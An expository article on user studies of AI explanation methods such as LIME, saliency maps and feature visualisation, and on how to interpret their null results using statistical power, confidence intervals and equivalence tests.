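# What null results from user studies of AI explanations mean for interpretability research

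## Explanations, their readers and the question a null result raises

Interpretability research develops ways to show why a machine-learning model behaves as it does. These are needed because engineers do not write the model's rules. They specify how it learns from data, and the result is a large collection of numbers that nobody can simply read. Researchers have proposed hundreds of techniques for turning those numbers into something a person can use, but they have tested relatively few of them on people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 20% of evaluation projects involve human subjects. In many of the existing trials, people who had the explanations did no better than people who had none.

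*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) is a typical case. The researchers paid crowdworkers to learn how a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get about 60% of these labels right, against 89.8% for the classifier, which was built on the language model BERT, so the classifier presumably relies on cues that most people miss. Each participant read a review, guessed the classifier's label and then saw the actual label it gave. One group of 25 saw only the label and the classifier's confidence in it. Two other groups of about the same size also saw highlights on the words that had counted most towards the label, as calculated by one of two popular techniques. Over 30 reviews and some 90 minutes, the group without highlights guessed correctly 57.1% of the time, and the groups with highlights did so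 56.4% and 56.6% of the time.

Participants acted on the highlights but still could not predict the classifier any better, so inattention does not seem to be the reason. They could also edit the reviews and watch the verdict change, and over 40% of their edits fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, about twice what chance would give.

A research group developing a highlighting technique of this kind cannot tell from the percentages alone what it should do differently. Highlights can fail to help for quite different reasons, and those reasons call for different work.

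### Explanation methods and their readers

An explanation method produces an account of why a model behaves as it does, or of what some part of the model does. LIME, one of the two techniques in the hotel study, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of a single review, records how the classifier responds to each copy, and fits a simple linear model to those responses. The weights of the linear model serve as the explanation.

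LIME's output is also a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In one review from the study, the highlighted words were "My" and "family", a hint that the classifier associates talk of family with fake reviews. The other technique, integrated gradients, computes its scores by moving in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adding up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way.

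Attributions show a person which inputs matter, but not what the model computes between input and output. Other methods examine that computation. Feature visualisation produces a synthetic image optimised to activate a chosen part of a vision model as strongly as possible; for a unit that responds to dogs' faces, the image might be crowded with snouts and eyes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) as a small number of active features, each meant to be interpretable. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, applied one to a model that guesses people's professions from their biographies. For the class "dentist", they found a feature that they could summarise with words such as "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth".

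All of these need a reader, someone who receives the explanation and acts on it, such as a developer looking for a bug or an applicant whose loan a model has refused. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarises Zhou and Danks's argument that a model is interpretable for a particular audience rather than intrinsically, and that engineers, users and affected people want different things from it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) had already suggested that the reader's expertise and available time would matter, since a doctor at the bedside has moments for an explanation and a scientist may have days. But it assumes that the reader is human, because it defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human".

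We can no longer assume that the reader of an explanation is a person. In *ConSim* (2025), Antonin Poché and his coauthors gave explanations to a language model and measured how well it could use them.

### Predicting the model

Participants in the hotel study were trying to predict the model's output, and how well a reader can do this is called simulatability. The term has shifted in meaning since Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used it for a demanding property of the model itself. In his sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. A short decision tree meets this standard, but a deep network does not, and Lipton pointed out that neither does a sufficiently large linear model or an unwieldy list of rules.

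The later and now usual sense requires only that the reader get the right answer, by whatever method. It comes in two forms. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output on a new input, as when a crowdworker reads a new review and guesses that the classifier will label it "fake". In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output on an edited version of that input. For example, the reader might predict whether a review the classifier called fake would still be called fake if "My husband and I" became "We". Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed a counterfactual task in which the reader says what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned it into a prediction task because predictions are easier to collect in quantity than changes that people have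 to devise.

In the forward version, an explanation left on the screen during the test may give the answer away. LIME, for instance, can come with the model's predicted probability attached. Careful studies therefore show explanations while people learn and remove them before people predict the model's output.

A null result is a comparison in which the researchers found no statistically significant benefit of the explanation. The hotel study had a null result for each technique. For LIME, the estimated effect on guessing was within a tenth of a percentage point of zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points worse to 5.4 points better.

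### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want explanations because some goals can't be fully specified. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car must behave safely, or fully define fairness for a loan model, so no test score can show whether the system is acceptable. An explanation lets a person check the system's reasoning instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for one when the problem is well studied or mistakes have minor consequences, as in sorting letters by postal code.

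An explanation should therefore be useful for something. Doshi-Velez and Kim classified the ways of testing whether it is useful by how closely they resemble its actual use, and their classification has become standard.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If the explanations are supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors should use them to diagnose patients while the researchers count the errors. If the experts have little time, they can do a simpler or partial version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted the explanations compared with a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by other people help with the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and costs the most.

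Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or perform forward or counterfactual simulation. The hotel study belongs at this level because predicting a review classifier's output is not part of anyone's real job. Researchers can recruit more participants for less money and assess an explanation's general quality without tying it to one application.

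Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal proxy for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a new method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy, but they also accepted it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

Each cheaper level of evaluation is useful to the extent that its results predict those at the level above it. We can learn about a real task from a simplified one only if the simplified one keeps the factors that matter, and in 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim listed identifying those factors as an open problem.

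### Why prediction came to stand for understanding

Researchers largely settled on simulatability to test people's understanding of a model. Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers with user studies and name forward simulation as one of the most prominent tasks for this.

Researchers can score a person's prediction by comparing it with the model's output, whether or not the model was right about the review. They don't need to agree on the model's "true" reasons, which nobody knows. Many studies instead ask people whether they understand, but Rong and colleagues found that what people believe they understand often differs from what they can show they understand.

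Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, give the fullest defence of the idea. They argue that people call a linear classifier interpretable because they can form a mental model of it and work out what it will do with inputs they have not seen. On this view, understanding the rules a model uses means being able to apply them. They also cite a large psychology literature which holds that explanations serve to support learning and generalisation, so a good explanation should carry over to new cases. They object that the usual automated tests measure faithfulness (how accurately an explanation describes what the model does) and leave the human out. The full list of a network's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation but of no use to anybody. An explanation does badly on a prediction test if it is wrong or if people cannot understand it.

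Their measure makes the comparison explicit:

Utility-K = P(ψ_K(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ_0(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output on a new input x, ψ_K(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied K examples with explanations, and ψ_0(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied the same examples without them. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. For the LIME group in the hotel study, the value is 56.4/57.1, or about 0.99.

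Cost surely played a part too. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $1.40 for a session of five to eight minutes and estimated that evaluating one method in one scenario cost about $50, far less than a trial with doctors.

Prediction is a proxy for understanding, as Arora and colleagues call it, and it could fail in two ways. A person who knows the subject might predict a model's outputs well without knowing anything about how it works, because the model is usually right. A person might also learn something true and useful about a model but be unable to use it to predict the model's outputs.

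### Three diagnoses

The research group with the highlighting technique has a null result for two feature attribution methods, from a human-grounded evaluation that used forward simulation. The group can look for the fault in three places.

The fault may lie in the explanation method. Its highlights may have carried too little information about the classifier, described it wrongly, or described it correctly in a form that people could not use. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods, found clear benefits in very few cases, and concluded that current methods leave "significant room for improvement". Colin and colleagues doubted that refining attributions would be enough and called for methods that supply a different kind of information. If the method is at fault, the aim was sound and the test was valid, so the researchers should improve or replace the method and use the study as the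 standard for judging the new version.

A null result may come from a flaw in the study. Arora and colleagues suspect this of their own result. They argue that simulating a model after seeing a handful of examples is hard, and that participants may learn a few real associations between words and verdicts without knowing how the classifier combines them. They therefore also had participants edit reviews to lower the classifier's confidence, a task in which knowing even one correct association helps. Other criticisms of this kind concern who took part, how many people took part, or how closely the task resembled something people need to do. If the study is at fault, researchers should run a better experiment before changing their technique. Rong and colleagues offer a checklist that includes a comparison group without explanations, a suitably difficult task close to the intended use, and hypotheses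 registered in advance.

The remaining possibility is that the goal is mistaken. A person may be unable to understand a large model from any explanation short enough to read, in which case neither a better method nor a more careful study will help much. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that inspecting a model's features by hand has become impractical at current sizes, since sparse autoencoders alone extract millions of them. They do not conclude that the goal is mistaken, however, and they hold that human judgement remains essential. A research group that did draw that conclusion would stop designing for human readers. It might test only whether its tool gets some practical job done, or pass the explanations to an AI auditor, a language-model agent that investigates other models.

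The diagnoses can be true together, and weak methods tested in poor studies are not rare. But the group still has to decide which diagnosis should guide its next two years of work. If the study missed a real benefit and the group blames the technique, it will discard something that works. If the technique was useless and the group blames the study, better experiments will only confirm this more precisely. If the group gives up on human readers because of a fault specific to highlighted words, it abandons a goal that another method might have reached.

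The same choice arises when the readers are language models, as the 2026 experiments by Poché and colleagues illustrate. They had language models make the predictions, given three types of explanation: attributions, written justifications, and concepts drawn from the internals of the model being explained. For three of the four language models the gains were small, and for the fourth the pattern reversed. Poché and colleagues suggested that the explanations might have contained little that the language models did not already know, or that the language models might have ignored useful explanations because it was easier to solve the classification task directly. Since the same pattern appeared across all three types of explanation, they thought a shared flaw in the test was more plausible than three separate failures of the explanation methods, but they could not rule out those failures.

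## What user studies of explanations have found

The hotel study is one of several experiments in which people had to predict a model's output. Other researchers have asked people to predict what activates a single part of a network, or to make their own decisions with a model's advice. Explanations have helped more with some of these tasks than with others, and whether they appear to help often depends on what the comparison group received.

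### Predicting the model's output

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment that gave 280 crowdworkers a good chance to learn the habits of a model that answers questions about photographs. The model had quirks that a person could pick up, such as sometimes giving the dominant colour of the whole picture when asked about the colour of a small object. Each worker saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. They practised on 50 of the images and took a test on the other 50.

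Some workers in the explanation groups saw a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. Others saw a map of the image regions and question words to which the model gave most weight. The rest saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the image regions that contributed most to an answer. None of these explanations produced a statistically significant gain, whether workers had them throughout, only during practice or only during the test.

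Feedback, however, improved workers' predictions. Workers who saw the model's answer straight after each practice guess predicted 51% of its exact answers in the test, against 21% for workers who got no feedback. On the easier task of predicting whether the model would succeed or fail, feedback raised accuracy from about 63% to about 76%. People could learn this model from 50 examples, so neither an impossible task nor idle workers can explain the null result.

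Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict the model's failures. A network given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for one given the question and ordinary image features. The heatmaps therefore seem to contain some information about when the model fails, even if people did not extract it. The researchers gave these figures only for perspective and drew no conclusions from them about how people compare with machines. They also mentioned that when they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

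Some workers in that study had an explanation of the very case they were predicting. If anything this should have helped them, so it doesn't account for the null result, but it would have made a positive result hard to trust. Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to avoid this and three other problems. Their forward test worked as follows:

- Participants studied explanations of one set of examples and made predictions about a different set.
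- They took the test twice, first after studying 16 examples without explanations and then after studying the same 16 with explanations. The first score served as the baseline.
- The model had got half of the test cases wrong, so participants could not succeed by working out the true answer and assuming that the model would agree.
- They had to answer every item. If people can skip items, a method that covers only a few cases looks better than it is.

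In the counterfactual test, the explanation of the original input stayed in view while participants made their predictions. The forward test still has one weakness, because seeing the same examples twice might help people a little even without explanations. This would again bias the results in favour of the explanations.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses. Some judged a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and others a model that predicts from a person's record whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Each participant worked with one of five explanation methods, and ten returned for a second test with a different method and dataset.

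LIME was one of the five methods. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the prediction is very likely whenever a certain word is present. The decision-boundary method listed a short series of edits that would flip the prediction. The prototype method showed the most similar case from a set of typical examples, and the composite method combined the other four.

The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, after they received explanations. The first two columns of figures group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by type of test. Statistically significant results are in bold.

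| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

The two clear benefits came from LIME, which helped people predict the income model (average accuracy before explanations was about 71%), and prototypes, which helped in the counterfactual test (about 63%). Both gains are large enough to matter in practice. But in a table of twenty comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no method had any effect, so I would want both results repeated before building on them. The prototype method is a classifier that predicts by comparing inputs with stored examples, so its users were predicting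 a model that the researchers had built to be explained. The prototype result therefore doesn't show that prototypes would help people predict an ordinary network.

Individual test items hint at why explanations help in some cases and not others. One film review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model classified it as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had given both of those words positive weights, which suggested that the model would still classify the review as positive, and it did. Users of LIME and prototype explanations gave five correct responses out of six, up from three of six before they saw the explanations.

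In another review, Anchor's rule had one condition, that the review contain the word "bittersweet". The edit changed that word to "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave users no basis for an answer. The word was sufficient for the original prediction, but users had to judge whether it was necessary. Hase and Bansal concluded that better methods would have to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones.

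In the hotel study, Arora and colleagues tested BERT and a linear classifier that adds up one weight for each word, a kind of model that people often call interpretable. The weights describe the classifier completely, so explaining it doesn't require LIME or Anchor. Participants who saw the weights as highlights predicted its verdicts correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for participants who saw no highlights, a difference that was not significant. The highlights were accurate, so inaccuracy in the explanation can't account for this result. It may have mattered that participants saw weights only for the words in each review, and would have had to remember them and add them up to predict the next verdict.

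The 2026 experiments by Poché and colleagues, with language models as the readers, also found mostly small gains.

### Changing the model's output

In the hotel study's editing task, participants had to lower the classifier's confidence without changing what the review conveyed about the stay. They practised with highlights and took a test without them. In all, 173 people took part, across two classifiers and several types of explanation. The explanations did make a difference on this task.

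For the linear classifier, people who had practised with the weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 percentage points in the test, while the comparison group lowered it by 5.9. Arora and colleagues report this difference as significant, but it falls just short of significance in the regression that also accounts for which set of reviews each person received.

For BERT, practice with LIME or integrated gradients did not improve people's performance in the test. Integrated gradients helped people only while the highlights were on the screen. The researchers then collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews, had BERT classify each one, and trained a linear model to predict BERT's classifications, which it did correctly 88.2% of the time. They used this linear model to explain BERT. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's weights, and another saw the same highlights plus a list of 40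 words, the 20 most strongly associated with each class.

| Explanation of BERT during practice | Correct predictions | Confidence lowered in test (points) | Verdicts flipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Imitation's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Imitation's weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

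People who had practised with the word list flipped BERT's verdict on nearly a third of the test reviews, more than twice the rate of the comparison group. This is one of the clearest successes in the literature, but the same people were no better than other participants at predicting BERT's verdicts. A study that measured only prediction would have found no benefit from the word list.

It is unclear how much the success reflects understanding, since about one edit in five in the test used a word from the list, and some participants may have memorised a handful of these words. The list would still be useful to someone who wants to know whether a fake-review detector is easy to fool. It describes BERT's behaviour across thousands of reviews, whereas LIME and integrated gradients explain one review at a time.

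### Predicting what a unit responds to

For several years, many researchers relied on synthetic images from feature visualisation to learn what the parts of a vision model respond to. A much simpler method is to run a large collection of photographs through the model and pick out those that activate a given part most.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared feature visualisations with natural images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used Inception V1, an image classifier used in much of the earlier work on feature visualisation. In each trial, a participant saw a set of reference images for one unit of the network, then had to choose which of two new photographs activated that unit strongly. Chance accuracy was 50%.

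The 10 participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs. They also answered faster and with more confidence when they saw photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again helped more than synthetic images, and experts did no better than lay people. Photographs also helped more for units that the technique's developers had picked out as especially interpretable.

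Feature visualisations helped a great deal compared with nothing, so this isn't a null result in the usual sense. A study that made only that comparison would have reported a success. But the visualisations helped less than photographs, which need no optimisation. Borowski and colleagues had meant the photographs only as a baseline, and they argue that any new visualisation method should have to beat them.

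Supporters of feature visualisation replied that a synthetic image should contain only what causes a unit to respond, whereas photographs also contain whatever happens to occur alongside it. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will be full of dogs' faces, and a person can't tell which of the two matters. Supporters therefore argued that the task in the first study was too easy, because someone who believed that the unit responded to faces would still have chosen the right photograph.

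Prompted by comments from reviewers and audiences, most of the same team tested this objection in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They selected photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each. A square patch covered the region that mattered most to the unit in one copy and a region that mattered little in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to activate, they should help participants most on this task.

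In all, 323 crowdworkers took part. Each worker in the main experiment saw either no references or one of four kinds: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds, and 60% without references. Chance was again 50%. The four kinds did not differ significantly from one another, and all of them beat having no references.

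Each kind of reference raised people's accuracy by about seven percentage points. That gain may overstate the references' value, because simple rules of thumb do nearly as well without them. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object is uncovered gives the right answer about 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so a lack of effort or expertise can't be the main reason for the low scores.

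The averages combine very different results for different units. People did very well on a few units, such as one that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern, but were not far above chance on many others. They also did better when covering the important patch changed the unit's response more. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a square of fixed size often can't cover exactly the feature that matters, which limits how well anyone could do at this task.

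### Making decisions with a model's advice

A doctor or a loan officer who uses a model wants it to help them make good decisions. An experiment on whether explanations help has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model's prediction, since people usually receive the two together. If people who receive both do better than people who receive neither, the prediction alone may be responsible.

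Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, separated the effect of seeing a model's guess from the effect of seeing an explanation of it. They asked 1,058 crowdworkers to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. A control group guessed without help, and a second group saw the model's guess. Three more groups saw the model's guess together with a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that counted most. One of these three groups saw real explanations of the model, made with integrated gradients. Another saw maps from a different model, deliberately trained to rely on the brightness of the background. The last group saw random blobs placed away from the face, as a kind of placebo.

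| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Model's guess with real saliency map | 8.0 |
| Model's guess with map from the faulty model | 8.5 |
| Model's guess with random map | 8.7 |

The model's guess improved people's accuracy, but the maps, good or bad, made no significant difference. The results fell in the order we would expect if good explanations helped slightly. But the study had enough participants for a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between groups, so any benefit was probably smaller than that. Another group saw no map and got its advice from "Pat", a cartoon character who, according to the instructions, wasn't perfect. This group also had an average error of 8.0 years.

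Explanations might also help by warning people not to trust a bad model. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses of age were to the model's. People who saw maps highlighting the wall behind a person's head did not trust the model significantly less than people who saw no map, even on photographs where its guess was far off. Some noticed that the maps made no sense. One participant said the model had recognised faces poorly, but went along with it because its ages sounded about right. This is worrying for anyone who hopes explanations will let users catch a model that is right for the wrong reasons.

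People may also look at explanations less closely than researchers assume. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then made a final choice. In the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and about 87% of participants missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

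Participants' accuracy did not seem to suffer. It rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, and those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right at least as often as those who took longer. The hidden instruction was also in an unusually easy case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. People took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them, so they may have read explanations more closely when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues concluded that the test was too well hidden to measure how seriously people took the task.

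Explanations have helped in some decision studies. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments, one on spotting deceptive text and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions in the first experiment, but people did not improve much in the second. The reanalysis estimates that, in the second experiment, an ideal decision-maker given both people's unaided judgements and the explanations would do almost no better than one given the judgements alone. The explanations added very little to what people already knew, presumably because most people can tell a good review from a bad one, so they could hardly have improved decisions.

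Highlights on fake hotel reviews did not help people predict the classifier's output. This is a little surprising, because people find deceptive text much harder to judge, which leaves more room for help. One possible reason is that an explanation of a single case can reveal the model's prediction. When the model is much better than people at a task, they can improve by following its predictions without understanding how it works.

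Language models can now write fluent explanations, but these have not clearly helped people make better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's prediction made more accurate decisions than the AI. About the same share did so with neutral written explanations. The share was lower in the two groups for which the researchers varied how persuasive the explanations were. These comparisons were exploratory, but they give no sign that more convincing explanations lead to better decisions.

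### Pooling the decision studies

There are now enough experiments of this kind for meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Meta-analyses usually report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results, mostly on non-generative AI systems. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Providing explanations did not change the second result.

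The same researchers have since had AI agents repeat their analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, people gained more from the AI's help in experiments where it provided an explanation than in experiments where it did not (p = 0.002).

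This is probably the most encouraging recent number for explanations, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks. The gain is measured against people working alone, so it includes whatever the AI's answers contributed. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, say that it can't establish causes, and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They also found that crowdworkers gained less from AI help than other participants, which matters because many of the experiments above relied on crowdworkers.

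*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), a smaller meta-analysis of classification tasks, comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanations themselves. It found that people did better with explained AI advice, but that the explanations were not the decisive factor in the improvement. The type of explanation seemed to matter very little. Study quality mattered more, since the estimated effect of explanations varied with a study's risk of bias.

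An average effect near zero can hide conditions under which explanations help, and one such condition may be feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, rechecked the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis to see whether participants learned the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the studies gave any participants this feedback. People who had explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better of person and AI alone (g = −0.31). People who had both tended to do better than that benchmark (g = 0.3), but this estimate rests on 24 results and the true effect might be zero.

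The idea is plausible, because someone who never learns whether the AI was right can't discover which explanations accompany its mistakes. But Berger and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. The 2018 photograph experiment did vary it, though for a different task, predicting the model's behavior, and explanations didn't help even the workers who received feedback. I suspect many explanations need feedback to be useful, but feedback evidently isn't enough.

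### Asking people whether explanations help

These experiments would be much easier to run if researchers could ask people which explanations help them. Hase and Bansal tested this by having participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite method got the highest ratings, yet the composite method produced no clear improvement on either type of data. In the counterfactual test, where people rated an explanation and then made a prediction with it, higher ratings were not associated with more correct predictions. Hase and Bansal add that this does not prove there is no link.

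The age-guessing experiment by Chu and colleagues gives a starker example. Participants rated how understandable and reasonable the saliency maps were, again out of 7. The real maps scored 5.37, those from the faulty model 5.05, and the random blobs, which contained no information about the model, 4.71. Participants noticed some difference, but a developer who received an average of 4.71 from users would probably take it as mild approval.

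Results in the wider literature are similar. In the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations generally increased people's sense that they understood a model, but had mixed effects on tests of their actual understanding. Borowski and colleagues reviewed the experiments available in 2020 and counted slightly more with positive effects than with inconclusive or negative ones. Most of the measured effects are small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the successes tend to be specific to one kind of data, one task or one comparison group. Favourable ratings from users don't help identify these successes.

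## What a null result can show and what it leaves open

A null result in these experiments does not by itself show that the explanation made no difference, though researchers in other fields often draw that conclusion from null results. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles. They estimated that in 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding, the researchers took it to mean that there was no effect.

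A useless explanation will usually produce a non-significant result, but so can a useful one if the study is small or people's scores vary a lot. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend asking instead whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The research group with the highlighting technique needs to know this before it looks for a cause of its null result.

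### How much the data leave open

Hase and Bansal report the uncertainty of each estimate in their experiment. On the income records, students who received Anchor's rules became 5.01 percentage points more accurate, but other students or other records would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary across such repetitions, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

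Anchor's estimated effect is 5.01 ± 8.58 points, or from about −3.6 to +13.6. This interval includes zero, so the result is null. But it also includes gains larger than the 11.25 points that made LIME one of the experiment's two successes. Based on these data, Anchor could be slightly harmful, useless or better than LIME.

### The chance of detecting a real gain

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when the true effect has a given size. Suppose that Anchor really does raise accuracy by 5 points. Suppose also that estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true effect, with the same spread whatever that effect is. Then:

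Standard error = 8.58 / 1.96 = 4.38 points

Power = P(Z > (8.58 − 5) / 4.38) + P(Z < (−8.58 − 5) / 4.38) = 0.207 + 0.001 ≈ 21%

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and 8.58 is the size an estimate must reach, in either direction, to be significant. An experiment like this would miss a real 5-point gain nearly four times out of five. The normal approximation seems good enough, since it gives a p-value of 0.25 for Anchor's result, and Hase and Bansal got 0.234 by resampling their data.

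A result that is so likely either way should hardly change anyone's mind. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that Anchor has no effect and that it adds 5 points. The probability of a null result is 95% if there is no effect and 79% if there is a 5-point gain, so by Bayes' rule:

P(no benefit | null result) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.79) ≈ 55%

A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the explanations had no benefit should raise that to 55% after the study's null result. If the study had had 80% power, the same result would have raised it to 83%.

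The estimate is more informative than the fact that it was not significant, and here it supports a benefit. An estimate of 5.01 is almost exactly what a true 5-point gain would produce on average, and it is 1.9 times as probable under that gain as under no effect. It should therefore lower a reader's belief in "no benefit" from 50% to about 34%. This evidence is weak, and the 34% figure depends on considering only these two possibilities, but it shows that a null result can be evidence that an explanation helps.

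To have 80% power, the study would need a standard error of 5 / (1.96 + 0.84), or about 1.8 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of responses, so it would need about six times as many responses, roughly 1,300 instead of 215, for one explanation method on one type of data.

That calculation assumes the extra responses are as informative as the existing ones, which depends on who they come from. Responses from the same person are not independent, because someone who has understood Anchor's rules will tend to improve on more records than someone who hasn't. A standard correction divides the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's responses. With 50 responses per person and a correlation of only 0.05, for instance, 215 responses would be worth about 62 independent ones.

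Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling whole participants and whole test items when calculating their intervals, so the standard error of 4.38 already reflects it. But they had only a handful of people for most methods, and resampling so few people tends to understate the uncertainty, so the true power was probably below 21%. The sixfold increase would also have to come from new people. Asking the same students six times as many questions would add much less. Testing new students on the same records might also add much less, because some records are much harder than others.

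Low power also makes significant gains less trustworthy. In an experiment of this size, a true gain of 5 points reaches significance only when chance raises the estimate to about 8.6 points or more, and the estimates that reach significance average about 11 points. LIME's estimated gain on the same records was 11.25 points. The true gain may well be that large, but a true gain half that size could have produced the same result.

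### Ruling out a gain worth having

If researchers have decided how large an effect must be to matter, a study can show that the effect is smaller than that, though not that it is exactly zero. Statisticians call this threshold the smallest effect size of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with lower back pain mark how intense it is on a 100-millimetre line. Patients start to report feeling "slightly better" rather than "equal" at a difference of about 9 millimetres, so a trial that rules out an improvement of 9 millimetres or more has ruled out one that patients would notice.

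The threshold for an explanation depends on how much its users could benefit and the resources needed to develop it. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would make a researcher pursue the subject further. The group with the highlighting technique might decide not to spend two more years on a gain of less than 5 points. Other groups might choose 2 or 10. A threshold is more credible if researchers set it before they see the data.

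An equivalence test then checks whether the true effect lies within the threshold. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) introduced psychologists to a version that consists of two one-sided tests. With a threshold of 5 points, the researcher tests whether the data are inconsistent with a gain of 5 points or more and, separately, with a loss of 5 points or more. If they are inconsistent with both, the researcher can treat the effect as negligible. A simple way to run both tests is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

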